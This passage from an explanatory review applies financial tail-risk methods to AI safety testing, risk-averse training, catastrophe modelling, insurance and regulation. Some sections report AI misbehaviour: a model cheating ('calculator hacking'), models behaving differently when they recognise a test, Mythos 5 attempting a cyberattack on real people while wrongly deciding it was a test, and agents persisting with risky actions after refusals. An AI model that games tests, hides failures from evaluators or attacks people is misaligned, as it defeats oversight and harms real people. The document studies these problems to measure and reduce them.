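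The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained mostly on artificial tasks. The method also needs training prompts that include dangerous ones, so it helps when a small test set misses a danger the developer has seen before, but not when nobody has thought of the danger.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make tests more representative by using what people actually ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

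The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

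The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A safety multiplier of 3, like Basel's original one, would have covered only a small part of the difference. The error seems to have occurred mainly because the simulation did not faithfully reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. Without this problem, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

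Replayed conversations can't reveal much about the rarest failures. Before the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million failure. OpenAI acknowledges that tests targeting a particular danger can examine much rarer behaviour. But those tests may contain obvious signs that they are tests, whereas models take replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as they do real ones.

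### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured failure rate will be one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate will be zero, however many tests the developer runs. Importance sampling and extrapolation do not remove this error, because both estimate how the model behaves on queries that look like tests.

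The problem appears to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts from automated behavioural tests, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect of awareness.

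The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because a model that believes nothing is real may behave worse. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

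Developers can also monitor models outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring during training and use. Monitoring real use avoids artificial test conditions, but it can measure failures only after they happen.

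## Training AI models to avoid their worst outcomes

A developer who can estimate how badly a model fails can also train it to fail less badly. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that their failures would be easier to forecast. A more direct approach optimizes Expected Shortfall during training, so that training improves the model's worst outcomes instead of its average one.

Developers train AI models to avoid their worst outcomes within reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each attempt is called an episode, and the rule the model uses to choose its actions is called its policy. For a language model, an episode is usually a prompt and the reply, and the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings.

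### When the best average includes a disaster

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average reward. Suppose a trading agent can either sell the disaster insurance from earlier sections for a premium of 1 or buy a government bond that earns 0.1.

| Policy | Usual result | Worst result | Average profit | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell insurance | gain of 1 | loss of 99 | 0.2 | 79 |
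| Buy the bond | gain of 0.1 | gain of 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In 125 episodes, the insurance gains 1 about 124 times and loses 99 once. The profit is 25, compared with 12.5 from the bond, so ordinary training chooses the insurance. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) points out that an average weights outcomes only by their likelihood, so the policy with the best average may be catastrophic in some episodes.

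An agent trained to minimise the 99% ES would buy the bond. The confidence level controls how cautious the agent is. At 0%, ES is the average loss, and in this example the agent switches to the bond once the level rises above about 11%.

### One training step

In 2015 Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor worked out how to estimate, from sampled episodes, which changes to a policy would reduce its ES. The same year Yinlam Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Marco Pavone showed that a policy with a low ES also gives some protection against errors in the agent's model of its environment, much as ES protects a bank against an adversary who changes the probabilities. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, describe the standard training step:

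1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Rank them by total loss and estimate the VaR.
3. Discard all but the worst 1 − α of the episodes.
4. Make the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each loss exceeds the VaR.

In symbols, the adjustment to the policy is proportional to

−1/((1 − α)N) × Σ (Lᵢ − VaR) × ∇ ln π(i)

where the sum covers the worst episodes, Lᵢ is the loss in episode i, and ∇ ln π(i) is the change that would make that episode's actions more likely. The minus sign reverses it.

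Suppose the trading agent currently sells insurance half the time. In 1,000 episodes it will make about 500 sales, of which about four will end in disaster. The 99% level covers the ten worst episodes, which are the four disasters and six bond purchases, because a bond earns less than a sale without a claim. The VaR is therefore −0.1. Each disaster gets a weight of 99.1 and the bond purchases get none, so the agent becomes less likely to sell insurance.

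### Wasted episodes

This step ran 1,000 episodes and used only ten of them. Even at the 95% level, a developer must run about twenty times as many episodes as in ordinary training to have the same number to learn from.

Training only on the worst episodes discards the successful ones. In one common test, the shortest route through a maze passes a guard who imposes a penalty of random size, and a longer route avoids the guard. If a few early episodes happen to take the longer route, they will not be among the worst, so the model learns nothing from them. Ido Greenberg and colleagues called this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

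Learning can also stop altogether. The trading agent's 1,000 episodes have about a 2% chance of containing no disaster. The ten worst would then all be bond purchases with the same loss, so every weight would be zero and the policy would not change.

Greenberg and colleagues start with ordinary training, phase in caution, and run difficult conditions more often than they would naturally occur, which requires at least partial control over the training conditions. Mead and colleagues add that a model may get stuck with the policy it learned before caution was phased in. They instead keep every episode but cap its reward, so that a very good result counts no more than a fairly good one.

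One of their tests is a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and plays six rounds, with an 80% chance of winning each bet. The table compares three simple policies.

| Share of tokens bet each round | Average final tokens | Average in the worst fifth of games | Average with results capped at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 268 | 0 | 5.8 |
| A quarter | 37 | 17.2 | 21.0 |
| None | 16 | 16 | 16 |

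An agent that bets everything has by far the best average, but it ends with nothing in 74% of games. With the cap, betting a quarter scores higher, though this caution gives up 86% of the average winnings. Mead and colleagues proved that if the cap equals the VaR of the policy that is best under ES, maximising the capped average finds that policy. This value isn't known in advance, so their method estimates it from recent episodes and adjusts it during training. The method did better than existing ones in several standard tests.

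### Plans that look wrong part-way through

A plan with the best average result from the start also has the best average from every later point, so ordinary reinforcement learning can work backwards from the last decision. ES lacks this property. Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's trips begin with an accident that causes a loss of 100. After the accident, the robot must either accept a further loss of 2 or gamble, with a 10% chance of losing 10 and a 90% chance of losing nothing.

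| After an accident | 99% ES of the whole trip | 99% ES of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss of 2 | 102 | 2 |
| Take the gamble | 101 | 10 |

At the start of the trip, the best plan is to gamble after an accident, because the trips with accidents already make up the whole tail and only their average loss matters. But a robot that recalculated after the accident would abandon the plan. Researchers call this time inconsistency. A robot that minimizes ES alone also has no reason to avoid losses of up to 100 on the other 99% of trips, because those losses do not affect ES.

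The best action in the same situation can depend on what happened earlier. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a four-step example in which policies that ignore the past earn at most 0.5 on average in their worst cases, while a policy that uses the past earns 0.75.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains that adding a running total of rewards to the information the model receives makes it possible to work backwards again. Once the reserve in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is fixed, the remaining task is to minimise an ordinary average, the average loss beyond the reserve. However, the model then gets feedback only at the end of an episode, which makes learning slow.

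In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) use the fact that ES is an average of VaRs. They add a VaR term to the training goal because VaR can be optimised step by step using all the episodes, which lets the model learn from successes as well as failures. In finance, by contrast, ES is usually easier to minimise than VaR.

Another option is to apply ES afresh at every step, which removes the inconsistency but changes the goal. An agent that applies a 99% ES to each of two independent steps plans for both to fall in their worst 1% of outcomes, which happens about once in 10,000 episodes. Mead and colleagues note that such agents can be too cautious or too optimistic, and that their level of caution is hard to interpret.

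### Fitting a tail during training

At very high confidence levels, even a large batch contains very few tail losses. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, ran 2,000 episodes per step at the 99.8% level, which would have left only four losses to average. They instead estimated ES with the peaks-over-threshold method, using the largest 2% to 21% of losses.

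In simulations, this method found the best policy faster than averaging the worst losses did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. The simulated losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is close to an ideal case for the method. It also did better in a more realistic test, where an agent decided how much of an option's risk to hedge, although neither method converged on exactly the right answer. Both methods had to estimate the effect of each policy parameter separately, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters or more.

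In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed this limit by calculating the effect of all the parameters at once. They trained a small neural network to hedge an option that becomes very costly to its seller if the share price jumps. The table compares its hedging losses with those of a network trained on the average of the worst losses. Both networks were trained to minimise the 99.9% ES.

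| | Averaging the worst losses | Fitting a tail |
|---|---|---|
| All simulated markets: average loss | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All simulated markets: 95% VaR | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Most extreme 0.1% of markets: average loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Most extreme 0.1% of markets: largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement in extreme markets did not worsen average results, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that it does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison, the two methods reached about the same 99.9% ES after 20 of 50 rounds of training, though the method that fits a tail got there more steadily. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's formula for the shape of the tail always gives a tail index above 2, so it would underestimate heavier tails.

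### Language models with adjustable caution

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) used ES to fine-tune two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone, even when the opening was scathing. The researchers first trained on all the replies in each batch, then gradually limited training to those with the lowest rewards.

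On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The last two scores varied a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The main drawback was reduced fluency, with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rising from 44.3 to 47.4. Training on a smaller share of the worst replies raised both the average score and the perplexity.

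A model trained this way has one fixed level of caution, but a medical assistant may need more caution than a story-writing tool. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the level an input to the model. At each training step they drew prompts and levels at random, and the model wrote several replies to each prompt at its assigned level. A second network estimated the VaR for each prompt and level, and they used Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to update both networks. The level of caution determines how the model blends five small sets of extra parameters, which add only 1% to its size.

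They trained their main model, which has 70 million parameters, on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of replies, and tested it at levels in between. The table gives average scores over the worst replies. The two models with fixed caution were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Model | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% |
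|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.57 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable caution | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched separate models trained for each level. Telling an untrained model how cautious to be had much less effect on harmlessness. A different language model also rated the adjustable model about as safe as the separate ones, so the gains probably do not depend on quirks of the original scoring model.

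On film reviews, the cautious model scored 0.10 lower than the less cautious one over the worst 80% of replies. This difference may be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was about 0.25. On harmlessness, the cautious model did better in both columns. However, the harmlessness score does not measure usefulness, so it would not show whether the cautious model had become less helpful.

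Liu and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the level, and they warn that someone could misuse it to make a model less cautious. They recommend restricting users to a tested range of levels in high-stakes settings.

### Choosing hard tasks in advance

A developer can avoid wasting episodes by predicting which tasks the model will do badly on and running only those. Earlier predictors estimated how hard each task was for the model before its latest update, but the update might have changed which tasks were hardest. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on recent tasks and their losses to estimate difficulty after the update.

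In one test, an agent had to land a spacecraft whose engine strength varied from task to task. Higher scores are better.

| Training method | Average score on the worst 10% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 185.5 |
| Older tail-focused method | 96.8 |
| Earlier predictor | 251.8 |
| New predictor | 265.8 |

In one of the five robotics tests, the older tail-focused method did worse than ordinary training on the tasks it was meant to improve, though both results were noisy. It beat ordinary training in the other four. The new predictor had the best score in four of the five tests and the second best in the other. In a walking test, it added 8% to the running time, compared with 34% for the older method.

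Wen and colleagues also tried the predictor on a language model solving arithmetic puzzles, but there it selected puzzles of medium difficulty. Average accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 62.5% with randomly chosen puzzles. The improvement is useful for training, but it is not evidence about rare failures.

### Failures that training misses

ES training can improve only the bad outcomes that occur during training, and a one-in-a-million failure may not occur even in a million episodes. Fitting a tail distribution to other kinds of failure does not solve this problem.

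The protection ES gives also depends on what a developer calculates it over. Liu and colleagues calculate it over the possible replies to each prompt and then average across prompts. This protects against a rare bad reply to an ordinary prompt. But if one prompt in 10,000 reliably produces a dangerous reply, that prompt gets only a ten-thousandth of the weight, just as in ordinary training.

The harm score must also detect the kind of harm that training is meant to prevent. A toxicity score that detects only insults will not teach a model to avoid politely recommending a lethal dose of medicine. False alarms can also be a problem. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the score gives a bad rating to every harmful reply and to 1% of harmless ones. Only about 9% of the badly rated replies are then harmful, so a model trained to avoid them mostly learns to avoid harmless replies.

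A low ES on the training episodes does not guarantee a low ES in use either, because the training has already adapted the policy to those episodes. A developer would need to test the policy on many new episodes. With 100,000 episodes, Pariente and Indelman's upper limit on the 99% ES still gives the largest possible loss a weight of 39%. The limit holds only if users' requests come from the same distribution as the test episodes.

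## Estimating and covering large harms from AI

Suppose a developer knows that a model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million. That failure rate does not determine how much harm will follow. Most dangerous replies may lead to nothing, because the person asking is only curious or lacks the skill to act on the answer, but one of them could contribute to a disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk, not as the risk itself. The harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended.

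To calculate VaR or ES for harms from AI, an analyst would need a unit of harm, a time horizon and a probability for each size of loss. Using the result as a bank does also requires someone who can bear the loss. A cyberattack comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, while human extinction meets almost none of them.

| | Large cyberattack | Pandemic | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Mostly money | Deaths, illness and money | Everyone alive, and all future generations |
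| Horizon | One year works fairly well | One year for the outbreak, longer for the harm | The answer changes with the horizon |
| Probabilities | Past attacks are a partial guide | Past pandemics say little about AI's contribution | No past cases, and nobody could record one |
| Who bears the loss | Firms, insurers and governments, up to a point | Governments and the public, in part | Nobody |

The horizon matters most for extinction. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the one-year 99% VaR is zero. Over a century the chance rises to 9.5%, and the 99% VaR is the whole population. The one-year 99% ES is a tenth of the population, or about 800 million deaths, although the only possible outcomes in the calculation are that no one dies or everyone does.

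A bank's ES can be read as the amount of capital that would make its position acceptable, but no amount of money makes an irreversible catastrophe acceptable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) therefore defines a risk measure that gives a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards instead of a sum of money.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The nuclear industry also had to estimate the probability of disasters that had not yet happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which divided possible accidents into smaller events and combined their probabilities. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years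 and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to an accident once in 100,000 years. Engineers can collect data on pipe failures and pump failures even if they have never seen the two happen together.

Neural networks have no parts with known failure rates, as pipes and pumps do, and a capable model may cause harm in a way nobody listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore relies more on structured judgement. Assessors go through a list of the model's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider the harm a model could cause by performing a task badly or by performing it too well. They then trace the steps from the model to the harm and rate the harm's severity and likelihood in broad bands.

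| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion |

At most levels the scale counts one death as $10 million. At level 4 this drops to $1 million, probably because of a missing zero. The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills one person in sixteen gets the same severity rating as human extinction.

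Suppose the assessors consider an attack in which criminals use an AI model to shut down a regional power grid in winter. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model can find a way into the grid's control systems | 25% |
| Someone uses it for this within a year, if it can | 20% |
| The attack kills at least 700 people, if someone tries it | 1% |
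| All three | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

This falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. At severity level 3, the framework's table gives a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. If the correct value of each of the three probabilities is three times as high, the result is 1 in 74 and the risk level rises to 6. If each is a third as high, the result is 1 in 54,000 and the level falls to 3. Modest errors in each step can therefore produce a large error in the result, even with broad bands.

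The same attack can also have more than one outcome. If one in 100 of these deadly attacks killed at least 40,000 people, that outcome would have a probability of 1 in 200,000 and also get a risk level of 4. The table generally gives similar levels to scenarios with similar expected deaths. A 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths (7 expected deaths) and a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths (5 expected deaths) both get level 6. The risk level therefore behaves more like an average than like ES.

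The headline result is the highest level among all the scenarios, so mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one. But ten separate scenarios at level 4 produce the same headline result as one, even though they make a disaster about ten times as likely. The difference appears only in a second table, which counts the scenarios in each band. The framework's software was still an early version in initial user testing when the paper appeared, so there is little evidence yet on whether different teams would reach similar results.

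### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

An assessment like this can include only disasters that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular process for thinking of more. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a group of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

Carpenter and colleagues model their proposal on an exercise that American insurers already carry out under a federal terrorism insurance programme. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which of its insured buildings and workers are in the area and estimate the claims. Much like a stress test, the exercise covers losses but not their probability, which Carpenter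 and colleagues would add.

The power grid attack would go through their process as follows, again with invented numbers:

1. The writers describe the attack in detail, including the date, the region, what the AI model did and how long the power stayed off.
2. The underwriters estimate that such an attack would happen once in 2,000 years and cost $10 billion on average.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for attacks that have already happened. Suppose these occur twice a year and cost $20 million each.
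4. The organisation running the process multiplies each frequency by its average loss and adds the results. This gives $40 million a year for known attacks and $5 million for the imagined one.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new total of $45 million.
6. The writers start on another scenario.

An analyst who used only past attacks would have estimated $40 million, which seems close enough, but the tail is very different because the imagined attack alone has a 99% ES of about $500 million. The proposal mainly estimates averages and variances, so anyone using it to prepare for a catastrophe would have to calculate the tail separately.

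The two groups work separately because people who spend weeks imagining a vivid disaster may come to think it likely. Underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a probability near zero. The paper's mathematical argument for this benefit assumes that underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. This is doubtful, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

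Describing a scenario in more detail makes its losses easier to estimate but its probability harder. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner on a particular morning is practically zero, so the scenario has to represent a whole class of attacks. If two classes overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, although some estimates for cyber losses imply that it is not. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that disasters may trigger one another and that a misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action nobody had imagined. They note that attackers could learn from published scenarios, and suggest keeping some private.

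*Dark Speculation* includes no loss estimates for AI disasters, so the process remains untested in the field for which it was designed.

### Published estimates for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did produce numbers. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. In each model,

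expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps, such as gaining access and running malicious code, and multiplied the steps' chances of success. Experts estimated how much AI would change each factor if it could solve particular problems on two hacking tests. The researchers then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the goal as estimating the yearly probability of at least one successful incident and its expected impact.

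The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The expected damage rose considerably further in a hypothetical case where AI could solve every problem on both tests. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the hypothetical case may now be more relevant.

Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine provided estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. A language model playing five different experts provided estimates for all nine models. The two sets of estimates agreed on some factors but not on the total.

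| | Language model's estimates compared with the human experts' |
|---|---|
| Chance of success at each step | within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Attackers, attempts and damage | up to 70% lower |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | lower, sometimes by a factor of more than ten |

The gap can become so wide because the estimates are multiplied together. If one person's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower than another's, their estimate of the total is 37 times lower. The human experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about harder hacking problems, and one estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its level without AI.

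The human experts' estimates gave a distribution so skewed that its average was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes. It may still understate the tail, because Murray and colleagues fitted curves with a maximum to quantities such as damage. No simulated attack can therefore cost more than a limit derived from an expert's answers. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for locating disagreements. For example, two experts can discover that they disagree about the number of attackers rather than AI's chance of success.

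### When copies of one model fail together

Risk models also have to account for how failures depend on one another. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be correlated. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, which is rarely justifiable.

Independence is especially doubtful for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending payments or changing software. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and an input that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail. Nagaraj and Lee write the loss from agent k as

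L_k = a_k × M × B + ξ_k

B equals 1 if a shared fault occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the loss the fault causes, a_k is agent k's exposure to it, and ξ_k is the agent's own separate loss, with average μ. If the exposures average 1 and p is no greater than 1 − α, then as the number of agents grows

ES_α(average loss per agent) → M × p / (1 − α) + μ

The result does not depend on the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a routine loss of 1 and a 0.5% chance of losing another 100. The table gives the 99% ES per agent when the agents have independent faults and when they all share one.

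| Number of agents | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 51 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 51 |

The expected loss is 1.5 per agent in every case. A test of a single agent would therefore give the same failure rate and the same average loss for both columns.

Using several models should help, but ES may not fall at first. If half the agents use a second model with its own independent 0.5% chance of a fault, the 99% ES is still 51. The worst 1% of outcomes now consists almost entirely of losses of about 50 per agent, instead of an even split between losses near 100 and losses near 0, so its average does not change, although a failure of every agent becomes 200 times less likely. With ten independent models, ES falls to about 12. Models from different developers may still share faults if their training data and methods are similar.

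Faults can also spread from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, how far a fault spreads depends on each agent's number of connections multiplied by the chance that the fault passes along a connection. If each agent has ten connections and the chance is 5%, the product is 0.5 and the fault dies out. If the chance is 20%, the product is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups limits such an outbreak to about 20% of them, unless an attacker starts one in every group.

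If agents imitate one another, so that each adds half of the others' average loss to its own, expected shortfall doubles from 51 to 102.

The formula requires the agents' separate losses to be independent and have finite variance. If those losses had a tail index below 1, they would not average out across agents, even if the agents had nothing in common. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and leave estimating real ones to others.

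They also conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce irreversible losses. This follows from their assumption that monitoring detects an action only after it has happened. A monitor that blocks a dangerous command before it runs would count as prevention, so the result is not an argument against all monitoring.

### What insurers cover

Insurers are wary of correlated losses because they rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. Many business policies were written without AI in mind and neither include nor exclude the losses it causes. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Specialised policies cover some AI losses. For instance, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI developers since 2018 against their systems performing worse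 than promised. Such policies normally limit the payout, so they are better suited to losses from a faulty product than to a catastrophe.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes pricing cover for each action an agent takes instead of for a whole year. The agent gets a reserve budget, and software quotes a charge for each risky action before it happens. Suppose the budget is 1,000 and the agent proposes a large refund with a charge of 300. The software allows the refund, which leaves 700. If the next refund has a charge of 800, the software instead drafts it for a person to approve.

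Chen sorts actions into seven classes: reading data, adding data, changing it, destroying it, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders. In tests on four kinds of task, the reserve needed to allow half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 for one kind to 6,457 for another, a factor of 22. In a live test with a small budget, the system prevented losses from all three models, though some persisted more than others in proposing risky actions after a refusal.

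This could work well for frequent, measurable losses such as mistaken refunds. But Chen considers it impossible to put a price on reversing a commitment to an outsider, and the fallback for such an action is to ask a person. Actions that only read data carry no charge. Answering a question about making a pathogen changes no database and spends no money, so a model's most dangerous reply might also carry no charge.

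### Liability beyond a firm's assets

Courts can make an AI developer pay for harm, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage could cover at most 1% of that damage from its assets.

| | Society's loss | The firm's loss |
|---|---|---|
| If the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
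| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 99% ES | $100 billion | $1 billion |

A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but it would save the firm only $10 million a year. The firm's saving would stay the same even if the possible damage rose to $10 trillion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

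Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy limit. If the developer had to buy $50 billion of cover, the insurer would charge at least $50 million a year for the risk and might insist on some safeguards, but the other $950 billion would remain unpriced. Developers have reasons besides liability to avoid a disaster, including their reputations and their own safety, but those reasons do not depend on an accurate estimate of the loss. Liability provides no incentive to avoid extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

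### Thresholds and safety margins

When nobody can pay for a loss, a regulator can limit its probability instead. A complete limit states the size of the loss, its maximum probability, and the period or number of uses over which that probability applies. Financial and aviation rules usually specify all three, but rules for AI do not.

| Rule | Size of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, for insurers | A loss larger than the required capital | 0.5% a year |
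| Aviation | A catastrophic failure | Less than 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| California's SB 53, for AI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice, for AI | Developers set their own criteria | None stated |

The expected number of failures depends on the number of uses as much as on the probability of failure per use. At aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would have one such failure per decade on average. If an AI service had the same failure rate per reply and gave a billion replies a day, it would average one catastrophic failure every day.

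California's law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they reduce them. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to include a safety margin, though they can choose its size. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The Code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor expert consensus defines the phrase.

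The Basel rules multiply a bank's ES by at least 1.5 and add fixed corrections for known errors. A margin for AI would have to work differently, because a developer usually cannot cover a danger by holding 1.5 times its size in reserve. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 50% on a test of hazardous skills, and decides to act at 40%. If better tools later raise scores by 15 points, a model that scored 39% will reach 54%, so the 10-point margin will have been too small. The developer would have to base the margin on how much scores rose after earlier tests.

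Developers' safety frameworks mostly use this kind of threshold, requiring stronger security or a pause in deployment when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise these frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and relying mainly on the developers' own evaluations. A pause is more like a trading limit than capital. It reduces exposure before a loss but cannot absorb the loss afterwards, so it depends on a timely warning.

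Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries already write them. A safety case can combine kinds of evidence that cannot be reduced to one number. But if the argument needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% certain, it has only a 77% chance of holding. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may define the intended use so narrowly that serious dangers fall outside it. Jackson and colleagues propose using estimates from risk models as evidence within safety cases.

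### Whether to put a number on it

One argument for numerical thresholds is that the alternatives are vague. Many developers' frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" in someone's ability to build a biological weapon, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a model provides it. Without an estimate of the risk, nobody can tell whether a safeguard reduces it by half or by a thousandth. Jackson and colleagues add that numbers would let governments compare AI with other dangers and set limits they could enforce. Building a risk model can be useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because the people building it have to state their assumptions.

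The main objection is that invented probabilities create false confidence. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 for the power grid attack came from multiplying three guesses, but a reader who saw only the result might take it for a measurement. Nobody could backtest the estimate either, because by the rule of three it would take about 6,000 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the probability was no higher. Carpenter and colleagues make the more basic point that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events. A developer that calculates its own risk also has the same incentive as a bank to prefer a model that gives a low estimate.

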